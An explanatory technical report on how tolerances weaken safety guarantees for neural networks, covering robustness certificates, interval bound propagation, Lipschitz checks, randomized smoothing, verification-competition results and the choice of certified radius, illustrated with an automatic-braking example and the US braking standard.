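# Safety guarantees that hold only within a tolerance

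## What a tolerance loosens in a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement that the system will behave acceptably under stated conditions, backed by a mathematical proof, a statistical bound or a set of test results. Most such guarantees for neural networks come with a tolerance, which is the amount by which the system may miss the guarantee's conditions while the guarantee still counts as holding. For example, an image classifier keeps its answer as long as the picture is not altered by more than a certain amount. A controller respects a limit to within a rounding error. A chatbot refuses dangerous requests in all but a small share of cases, or scores above a mark that its developer set before release. People shorten all of these guarantees to "the system is safe", which leaves out their different tolerances.

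### The guarantee without slack

In its strict form a guarantee reads: for every input in a region, the system as it runs has property P. Researchers who build verifiers, programs that try to prove such statements about neural networks, hold a yearly competition whose tasks have the same shape. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a task as a network, a time limit, a pre-condition that fixes the inputs and a post-condition that fixes the acceptable outputs. In symbols, with D for the region and S(x) for the set of outputs that the running system can give on input x:

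for all x in D and all z in S(x), z has property P.

S(x) is a set because the same input may produce different outputs on different runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, which computes with exact real numbers, from the deployed network, which rounds and may add numbers in a different order on each run. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in single precision. A proof about the theoretical network therefore may not hold for the deployed one, so the strict form of the guarantee needs the words "as it runs".

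In a hypothetical automatic braking system, a camera films the road, a neural network labels what is ahead, and a controller applies the brakes. The strict guarantee would be that the car stops without touching a stationary vehicle on every approach within a stated range of speeds, loads, light and road surfaces.

A real rule comes fairly close. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US road-safety regulator's decision on objections to its braking standard, upholds a requirement that vehicles avoid any contact in track tests at up to 100 km/h. Carmakers had asked for a tolerance in two places, and both requests fit the scheme below.

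### Four places where slack enters

**The region of inputs.** Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a vehicle, so engineers prove a property of the inputs near a recorded image x. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) defines the usual property, robustness, to mean that every input x′ within a given distance of x gets the same label as x. For the braking system, the guarantee might be that each of 500 recorded images keeps the label "vehicle" when no pixel changes by more than r. A proof of this for one image is a robustness certificate, and r is its radius. Unlike the other tolerances, a larger radius makes the guarantee stronger, because it covers more inputs.

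A tolerance can loosen the property being guaranteed. Let the stopping clearance c be the gap left between bumper and obstacle, negative if the car needed more road than it had. The strict property is c ≥ 0. With numerical slack δ it becomes c ≥ −δ, so with δ = 1 cm, a car that hits the obstacle because it needed another half a centimetre to stop still satisfies it. In their first request to NHTSA, the carmakers asked for a larger slack of this sort, a standard that allowed contact at speeds up to 10 km/h. The agency refused, saying that avoiding contact was practicable and met the need for safety.

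A tolerance can loosen the word "every" in a guarantee, so that it limits the share of cases that go wrong instead of covering all cases. For example, the guarantee may be that at most 1 stop in 1,000 ends in contact, with 95% confidence. The failure limit p, here 1 in 1,000, applies only to stops from the test distribution, the source from which the testers drew their cases. The confidence 1−α, here 95%, describes the procedure that produced the limit and is not the probability that this particular car is safe. If many teams applied that procedure to many cars, at most a share α of the limits they announced would be false.

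A tolerance can loosen the verdict. The car passed 99 of 100 test scenarios and the pass mark was 95, so it counts as approved. That approval is a decision someone attached to the score, which records what happened on those 100 runs. In the US case, the carmakers asked NHTSA to allow for variation between runs by accepting, for example, 5 passes out of 7, and NHTSA refused that too.

A requirement that allows no tolerance in the property or the verdict can be right and still be beyond most of the systems on sale. NHTSA refused to allow such tolerances in its automatic emergency braking rule. Its evidence in 2024 included one car that could meet the requirements, although the carmakers' association objected that even this car had made contact on at least one run at the hardest setting. In November 2026, in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two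 Years*, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

### Four cars

Any one of the four braking statements can be false while the other three are true, so a proof about pixels does not replace the road tests. Each of the four cars below makes exactly one statement false. In every case, δ stays at 1 cm, p at 1 in 1,000 and the pass mark at 95, and any contact counts as a failed stop.

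- The radar car has a fragile camera. On some recorded images the label flips after a pixel change smaller than r. A radar applies the brakes anyway, so the car never touches anything and passes all 100 scenarios. Only the statement about pixels is false.
- The car with hot brakes labels images reliably, but on long descents with a full load it runs two metres too far. Such stops make up 1 in 100,000, and the test track is flat. Only the statement about clearance is false.
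- The wet-road car touches the obstacle by half a centimetre in 2% of all its stops. That is inside δ, and the track was dry on the day of the test. Only the failure limit is false. (A sampling procedure with 95% confidence would issue the limit for this car at most one time in twenty.)
- The fog car touches by half a centimetre in dense fog and nowhere else, which comes to 1 stop in 100,000. The designers of the test, who like hard cases, gave 10 of the 100 scenarios to dense fog. The car scores 90, and only the statement about the pass mark is false.

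Each car fails one statement and satisfies the other three, so no statement follows from the other three together. The wet-road car is approved and the fog car is not, even though the wet-road car hits things two thousand times as often.

### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is a procedure, such as a program or a test protocol, that approves some systems and not others. It is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property being checked, and complete if it approves every system that has it. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, describes soundness as no false positives and completeness as no false negatives, which matches these definitions as long as "positive" means "approved".

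Many verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute bounds that always enclose the true outputs but may be too loose to show whether the system is safe, in which case the verifier returns "unknown". An "unknown" is not evidence that the system is unsafe.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A checker that approves nothing is sound, though Murray calls such a certifier vacuous. Szász and colleagues point out that a plain search for misclassified inputs, run on the deployed network, becomes a complete checker if it approves whenever it finds none. It then approves every safe network, since there are no such inputs to find, but it also approves any unsafe network whose faults it misses.

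Soundness and completeness are always relative to a property, and a tolerance weakens the guarantee by changing that property. For example, a checker that is sound for "clearance at least −1 cm" is not sound for "clearance at least zero".

### Lenient and strict tolerances

A lenient tolerance can let an unsafe system pass, so the guarantee is no longer sound with respect to the strict property. Under the 10 km/h tolerance that the carmakers asked for, a car that rolls into a pedestrian at 9 km/h would have met the standard.

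A strict tolerance can make a checker reject a safe system, so the checker is no longer complete. This happens when the tolerance widens the condition that describes the fault. Suppose the checker looks for a collision, c < 0, with the same one-centimetre tolerance as before, so that anything with c < 1 cm counts. A car that always stops with half a centimetre to spare is safe, but the checker reports a collision.

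In the verifiers' competition, a tool either proves a property or submits a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property fails. Earlier editions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that met the constraints only within a fixed tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that relaxing the constraints changes the problem. One tool could prove the original property while another submitted an input that violated only the relaxed one, and both contradictory answers could count as correct.

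For 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the input. They ran each submitted input through a fixed reference installation of the network. If the output met the conditions for a violation only to within 10⁻⁴, they put the counterexample in a separate class. It earned full points but did not count against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues fairly call this a compromise, because the reference installation also rounds, and a case very close to the boundary can still change class depending on the details of the computation. Still, the rule prevents a safe network from being officially classed as unsafe because of the tolerance.

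Some methods are designed so that the tolerance can cause a false alarm but not a false finding of safety. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines solvers that can check whether a system can reach an unsafe state. Their "no" is exact, but their "yes" is guaranteed only for a version of the question relaxed by δ.

In the braking example, δ, p and a pass mark below 100 all make the guarantee more lenient. The radius r can make it too lenient or too strict. If r is too small, a system that fails on a slightly dirty lens can still be certified. If r is so large that the altered image no longer shows a vehicle, even a perfect classifier fails. Tolerances on test conditions can also make a test stricter than intended. In one scenario of the US standard, very narrow cars faced a harder test than NHTSA had meant to set at the extreme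 of the permitted test conditions, so it amended the scenario.

### Tolerances, safety margins and measurement errors

A safety margin is extra clearance that somebody requires of the system, whereas a tolerance is a shortfall that somebody accepts. If the designers aim for a clearance of 50 cm and the rule requires none, the 50 cm are a margin. Such margins are routine. When NHTSA pointed out that nearly all tested cars braked much better than an older brake standard requires, the carmakers' association replied that manufacturers build compliance margins into their designs. A reader who sees "± 1 cm" in a guarantee therefore needs to know whether the system had a centimetre of extra clearance or was allowed to fall a centimetre short.

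Measurement error does not change the requirement, only how certain the inspector can be that it is met. If the test laboratory measures the clearance with a gauge that can be off by 2 cm, a reading of 1 cm is compatible with a collision. The standard remedy is a guard band, which *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, defines as the interval between the tolerance limit, which bounds the permissible true values, and the acceptance limit, which bounds the permissible readings. A laboratory that accepts only readings of 2 cm or more has a guard band of 2 cm above the limit at zero, a safety margin large enough to absorb the gauge's error.

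OIML also uses the term consumer's risk for the probability of accepting a non-conforming item, and producer's risk for the probability of rejecting a conforming one. These correspond to the harms done by lenient and strict tolerances. However, a better gauge reduces the wrong verdicts that measurement error produces by chance, but not those that follow from the tolerance itself. If the rule allows up to one centimetre of contact, a car that touches by half a centimetre will pass however accurate the gauge is.

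### Notation

The literatures on these guarantees developed separately and use ε and δ with different meanings. Murray and Szász and colleagues write ε for the radius of a certificate. Gao and colleagues write δ for numerical slack and ε for the size at which their solver stops subdividing its search space. In statistical learning theory, ε is commonly the limit on the failure rate and δ the probability that this limit is false. So "ε = 0.01" can mean a small change to every pixel or one failure in a hundred. The table lists the notation used from here on, in which δ is never a probability.

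| Symbol | Meaning | Often written elsewhere as |
|---|---|---|
| r | radius: largest input change that a certificate covers | ε |
| δ | numerical slack: amount by which each equation or inequality may fail | δ |
| p | failure limit: largest failure rate that a statistical guarantee allows | ε |
| 1−α | confidence: how often the procedure gives a true bound | 1−δ |

The word "tolerance" also has more than one meaning. In conformity assessment, a "tolerance interval" is the range of permissible values of a property, which OIML warns is not what statisticians mean by the term.

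## Robustness certificates: safe for every input within a given distance

The inputs that a robustness certificate covers form the ball of radius r around the certified input x:

B(x, r) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r}.

The classifier is locally robust at x if every x′ in this ball gets the same label as x. The ball around a photograph contains far too many images to test one at a time, so a certificate needs an argument that covers the whole ball at once.

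### Measuring the distance

The double bars in the formula stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes to pixel values into a single number. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. The common norms are:

- ℓ∞, the largest change to any one value. An ℓ∞ ball is a box.
- ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 ball is a sphere.
- ℓ1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

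The same radius allows very different changes in different norms. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a standard 224 × 224 colour image, it allows less than one step per value, so a certificate of that radius does not cover an image in which every value is one step brighter.

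Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove a general version of this and warn that a certificate in one norm can leave a model open to attacks in another. They add that such distances are a poor measure of rotations and shifts of the image. A radius is therefore incomplete without its norm. How large the radius r must be depends on the use, and the methods below take r as given.

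### Interval bound propagation

One way to cover every input in the ball is to calculate lower and upper limits on each neuron's value across those inputs. Interval bound propagation does this layer by layer, and for a toy network the calculation can be done by hand.

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. The first neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and the second computes x₁ − x₂. Each then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The results are the scores for "vehicle" and "no vehicle", and the higher score decides the label. At the input (2, 1) the scores are 3 and 1, so the label is "vehicle" with a margin of 2. To check an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.6:

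1. The inputs range over x₁ ∈ [1.4, 2.6] and x₂ ∈ [0.4, 1.6].
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ therefore lies in [1.8, 4.2], and the difference x₁ − x₂ in [−0.2, 2.2].
3. ReLU leaves the first interval alone and cuts the second to [0, 2.2].
4. The worst case pairs the lowest "vehicle" score, 1.8, with the highest "no vehicle" score, 2.2. Since 1.8 is less than 2.2, there is no certificate.

Yet no input in this ball changes the label. Where both neurons are active, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. Where the second neuron outputs zero, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8.

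The method fails here because it bounds each neuron separately. A "vehicle" score of 1.8 requires x₁ = 1.4, and a "no vehicle" score of 2.2 requires x₁ = 2.6, so no single input produces both. Interval bounds allow both at once, so they certify this input only for radii below 0.5, although the label is constant for all radii below 1. This error is conservative, since the method never certifies a fragile input.

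In a deep network, each layer starts from the loose intervals of the layer before, so the looseness can build up. Researchers accept this looseness because the intervals require little computation. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), computing them takes only two forward passes, or runs of the network.

Developers can also train a network so that its interval bounds become tight. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports that these bounds were very loose at the start of training and tightened as it went on. For one trained model at radius 0.1, interval bounds showed that at most 2.92% of test inputs could be misclassified. A solver that needed much more computation lowered that limit only to 2.23%.

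The other remedy is to split the ball. In the toy network, halving the range of x₁ is enough. For x₁ ∈ [1.4, 2.0] the worst-case scores are 1.8 against 1.6, and for x₁ ∈ [2.0, 2.6] they are 2.4 against 2.2. "Vehicle" scores higher in both halves, so the whole ball is safe. This strategy, called branch and bound, can decide cases that a single pass cannot, but a large network may need too many pieces to check in a reasonable time.

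### The Lipschitz check

A different approach bounds how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Let m(x) be the margin between the winning score and a competing one, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of that margin. Then for every x′ in the ball,

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L·r.

If m(x) > L·r, the margin stays positive throughout the ball, so the classifier cannot choose the competing class for any input in it. As Murray explains, the certifier repeats this check for each competing class.

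Suppose a network has a margin of 2.0 and L = 5. At r = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so at least 0.5 remains and the input passes. Because the inequality is strict, the input passes only for r below 2.0 / 5 = 0.4.

L is the constant for the margin, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) starts from a constant K for the whole list of scores. In the ℓ2 norm, the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the list, so K = 5 guarantees only that L ≤ 7.07. The certifiable radius then drops to 0.28, and the input can no longer be certified at r = 0.3.

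For an ordinary feed-forward network, a certifier can get a valid Lipschitz constant L by multiplying the layers' spectral norms, which measure the most each layer can stretch a change in its input. Iterative methods approximate these norms, and Murray points out that the approximations must not fall below the true values. Underestimating L makes the check unsound, whereas an overestimate only makes it stricter. In practice L is often much too large, because the product assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum, and because L has to hold for all inputs, including those far from x.

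Many researchers therefore design networks to make the check easier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of layers with built-in Lipschitz bounds, which allow a certificate to be computed in a single forward pass. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extends this approach to networks of one to two billion parameters. Murray shows that someone who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary images, so the check depends on trusting the network's supplier.

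### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, whereas interval bounds and Lipschitz constants require access to its internals. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, where g(x) is the label f most often gives to copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each pixel value.

If f gives the leading label with probability q_A and the runner-up with probability q_B, then, as Cohen and colleagues proved, g keeps its label within the ℓ2 radius

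R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q_A) − Φ⁻¹(q_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If only two labels matter, q_B = 1 − q_A and the formula shortens to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(q_A). With σ = 0.5 and q_A = 0.99, for instance, R is about 1.16.

The guarantee holds because moving x by a distance t moves the cloud of noisy copies by t, and most of the old cloud still overlaps the new one. Even for the least favourable f, the leading label's share of the vote is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_A) − t/σ), which stays above one half as long as t is less than R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from q_A and q_B alone.

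Nobody can compute q_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, 100 in the original experiments, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on a large number n of fresh noisy copies, 100,000 in the original experiments, and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on q_A that holds with confidence 1−α.
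4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, put it into the short formula and report the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The resulting certificate has a second tolerance besides r, called α, which is the allowed chance that unlucky sampling made the reported radius too large. Cohen and colleagues set α = 0.001. A laboratory that issued 10,000 certificates at this setting should expect up to ten to be false. Interval bounds and the Lipschitz check involve no such chance.

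Although α makes the certificate more lenient, sampling also makes it stricter. Suppose f gives the same label to every input, so the true radius is infinite. All 100,000 samples agree, but the best available lower bound on q_A is still α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9, the largest possible for any classifier at these settings. Ten times as many samples would raise this maximum only to about 2.2. Using an α a thousand times smaller instead would lower it to about 1.8.

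Real networks are often more robust than their certificates show. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and looked for label changes outside the certified radius. They found one within 1.5 times the radius for 17% of the certified images, and within twice the radius for 53%. The attack failed on the other 47%, but that does not prove those images were safe at that distance.

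The guarantee applies to g, which a deployed system can only estimate by sampling, so the system abstains when the vote is close. On ordinary ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 samples and 1% of the time with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's label but may be able to make the vote close enough that the system often abstains, which would be a separate problem in a braking system.

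### A constant label can be wrong

All these methods certify only that the label stays the same, whether or not it is correct. If a classifier labels a lorry "open road" throughout the ball, the certificate is valid even though the car does not brake.

Certificates are often for wrong answers. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, applied randomized smoothing to ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. About 70% of the images received a certificate, but only 56% had both a certificate and the correct label, so one certificate in five was for a wrong answer.

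Cullen and colleagues base a broader objection on this point. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, but papers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier go wrong. An image with a certified radius of 0.3 may be a clean image with the right label, or one that an attacker has already pushed so far into the wrong class that everything within 0.3 of it gets the same wrong label. The certificate is valid in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether an attack has taken place.

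Their extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with a probability of 0.75. Every input gets a certificate (the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5), but the certificates are useless. Cullen and colleagues conclude that present certificates may amount to "security theater", because people who hear the word "guaranteed" may drop other protections. They also argue that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model.

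The best reply, which Zargarbashi and colleagues give when describing how certificates work at run time, uses the symmetry of distance. Suppose an attacker can alter an image by at most r. If the received image is within r of the clean original, then the original is within r of the received image. A certificate of radius r for the received image therefore covers the original, and the two must have the same label. The car does not need to know whether someone tampered with the image, because only a change larger than r could have altered the label.

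Cullen and colleagues accept this reply's premise that the label stays constant if the attacker is known to keep within the certified distance. The reply does refute the stronger claim that a certificate carries no security information, since a certificate combined with such a limit on the attacker rules out a successful attack. But the limit has to be assumed separately, which may be reasonable for a fault known to add faint sensor noise but is much less so for a person who can put a sticker anywhere. The reply also doesn't resolve the problem of the classifier that ignores its input, whose label was worthless before any attack. Detecting that kind of failure requires a measure that includes correctness.

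### Certified accuracy

The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. A classifier that gives every input the same label is robust at every radius, but it scores badly because most of its labels are wrong.

Certified accuracy is often far below ordinary accuracy. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Ladner and colleagues list their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, one network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier could certify 66.0% as both correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained for a radius of 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by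 about 26 percentage points.

Certified accuracy also depends on how long the verifier is allowed to run. The first network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and a wider version had 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of images for the first network and 14.3% for the wider one. If all the unfinished cases were robust, the figures would rise to 72.6% for the first network and 74.6% for the wider one. The results therefore do not settle which network is more robust.

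Certified accuracy is an average over test inputs, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular new input is safe. If the braking network has a certified accuracy of 90% on its 500 recorded images, and new images resemble those, roughly 90% of them should be classified correctly and be certifiable, but the only way to know which is to check each one. A car that relied on certificates would have to run the check on every frame and have a fallback for frames that fail. This is conceivable with the Lipschitz check, which takes milliseconds, but Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image in 2019.

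Even then, the car could check only that the label is stable. Calculating certified accuracy requires the correct label, which testers have for recorded images but the car does not have on the road.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, and the main track had 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a refined form of bound propagation that tracks linear functions of the input instead of plain intervals. It solved 3,164 tasks, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

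A property counts as "solved" if it is either proved or refuted. The winner proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. The selection below gives its results by type of network.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
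| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| VGGNet-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The largest network in the main track had 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed changes to only a few pixels. The vision transformers were about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, because their architecture contains more complicated operations than ReLU. The shares of properties solved are not typical success rates. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excluded images that a simple method could already certify.

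On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner, but this result calls for caution. Under the competition's rules, a tool loses points for a mistaken proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers.

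Networks designed for certification can be much larger. The two-billion-parameter version of LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, compared with 35.0% for an earlier Lipschitz network from 2023. Randomized smoothing reached 56% at that radius in the experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, but each image took 2,000 forward passes and each certificate had a small chance of being false.

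### Cheaper certificates with a failure limit

The same paper, from November 2026, proposes avoiding most of that computation by replacing the certificate with a faster test, called a proxy, and limiting how often the proxy is wrong. In the main experiments, the proxy adds noise to the image once, runs the network once, and approves the image if the winning score exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, the researchers run the computationally demanding certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only images that fail it can lead to false approvals, so they choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of those images, after correcting for changes an attacker might make within distance r.

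The resulting guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attack within r has changed their label. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this limit α, but this report calls it p because it is a failure limit. It applies to the stream of inputs as a whole, so the failures may fall almost entirely on one kind of image. An ordinary smoothing certificate allows a 0.1% chance of sampling error for each input, whatever the input is.

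On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of the images, compared with 70% for full smoothing, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. Certification took one forward pass instead of 1,950. Determining the label still took 50 passes, so the total fell from 2,000 to 51. At radius 0.5, the proxy approved only 29% of the images, compared with 55% for full smoothing.

The 5% is a share of all inputs, including those that the proxy rejects. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee. The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration images, and only while new clean images come from the same source as those images. The error rate can exceed 5% in rare classes.

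Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate these errors, such as auditing large datasets or monitoring robustness. They also tested a version that runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. This version approved 72% of the images at radius 0.14 and needed an average of 829 forward passes per image. It doesn't correct the proxy's false approvals, because the full certificate runs only on rejected images.

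## How large a distance a certificate should cover

A robustness certificate relies on the unproven assumption that no change within the radius r alters the right answer. A proof that the label stays "vehicle" throughout a ball is useful only if every picture in the ball still shows a vehicle. A verifier cannot check this because it examines only the network, and whether a picture shows a vehicle depends on what people see in it.

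Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turn the premise into a quantity. Let O(x) be the true label of x, which in practice is the label that people give it. For an input x with true label y, they define

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a label other than y },

the size of the smallest change Δ that makes x an example of something else. A change that merely ruins the picture, so that nobody can label it, does not count. Engineers choose r, but nobody chooses ε*(x). It follows from the task and varies between images. In the ℓ2 norm, for example, a lorry that fills the frame has a larger ε* than a distant one made up of twenty pixels.

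If r is below ε*(x), every picture in the ball has the same right answer, but the certificate doesn't cover harmful changes outside the ball. A picture just outside it may still show the lorry while the network labels it "open road". If r is above ε*(x), the ball contains a picture with a different right answer, and the certificate proves that the network gives that picture the old, wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues call such a picture an invariance adversarial example.

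A radius that is too large makes a perfect classifier fail and can make a bad one pass. In a simplified version of a task from the same paper, each input is a pair of numbers. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign is the right answer. The second is +1 or −1. In the real world, the second number is almost unrelated to the right answer, but in the cleaned data used for training and testing, its sign matches the first number's in 99% of cases. In the ℓ∞ norm, ε* is ½, because a slightly larger change can flip the sign of the first number.

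A tolerance of r = 0.9 is both too strict and too lenient. A classifier that uses only the first number is always right, but it gets no certificate because a change of 0.9 can flip that number's sign. A classifier that uses only the second number has a certified accuracy of 99%, although it is right about half the time outside the tidy data.

### Certified digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image task on which researchers had made networks robust at large radii. Stroke pixels have values near 1 and background pixels near 0. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, a stroke pixel can fade to 0.6 and a background pixel can rise to 0.4, so a cut-off at 0.5 still separates the two.

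Large certificates can be easy to obtain if a classifier ignores changes that people can see. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The rounding removes most small changes, so the classifier is very robust. It also removes faint but visible strokes, so a picture that people read as a 4 may become identical to a 1.

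To find such pictures, the researchers wrote a program that took a test digit and searched the training data for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. The program then made the test digit more like that one, within the permitted radius. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

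| Alteration | ℓ∞ radius | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The researchers then tested another group's network, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automated alterations according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its detailed results. It agreed on 12% of the hand-made ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

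A network that never changed its answer would score almost exactly these figures. If people relabel 37% of the digits, such a network agrees with them on the other 63%, and if they relabel 88%, it agrees on 12%. The certified network kept the original test label for 96% of the automated alterations. Its proof was correct, but the premise that alterations within the certified distance leave the correct label unchanged was false.

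The researchers built these digits to break the premise, so the 12% does not estimate errors on ordinary handwriting. The digits were also hard for an undefended network, which agreed with people on only 51% of the relabelled digits at radius 0.4 and 33% at radius 0.3. But every robust network did worse, and one trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 agreed with people on none of the relabelled digits at that radius.

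Agreement also fell as the training radius grew, even at radii below 0.1. A small radius therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it, because training for robustness can also make a network too insensitive to changes larger than the training radius. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

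The 2019 paper reports the same human relabelling rates (21% at radius 0.3, and 55% for a separate attack that changed about 25 pixels by any amount), so the two papers are one body of evidence. That evidence comes from an easy dataset, but the argument about ε* applies to any task in which people can tell the classes apart.

### A distance that matches human judgment

One might hope to keep the certificates but replace the pixel norm with a distance that better matches human judgment. Tramèr and colleagues define a distance as aligned with human judgment if every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different label.

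Pixel norms match human perception poorly. In one experiment, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size, spread over the original, was invisible. Any ℓ2 ball centered on the original photograph that contains the noisy goldfinch therefore also contains the pineapple.

Constructing an aligned distance is provably as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one correctly labelled example of each class, one can classify a new picture by giving it the label of the closest example. Alignment guarantees that this label is right, so the network under test is no longer needed. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others.

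The lemma is narrow because alignment is a very demanding condition. It requires a picture of a red lorry to be closer to every other picture of a vehicle than to any picture of an empty road. A certificate needs only that nothing within r of x has a different right answer, and any norm meets that requirement if r is small enough. The lemma rules out a distance for which one radius would cover all harmless changes and no meaningful ones, but a certificate can still use a modest radius that covers some harmless changes, with no guarantee about the rest.

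### Where 8/255 and 4/255 come from

A radius of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most eight steps, and a radius of 4/255 by at most four. Tramèr and colleagues say the bound was meant to leave the meaning of the input unaffected, and many papers justify it by saying that people cannot see such changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), a typical example, uses 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR images and describes changes within the radius as often imperceptible.

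Researchers then reused the numbers from earlier work. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and researchers who want a place on it use the same radius. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses 4/255 for CT scans, tissue samples and other medical images because that radius is common for image data, citing RobustBench. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) states that, as far as its authors know, researchers have chosen the radii arbitrarily for each dataset.

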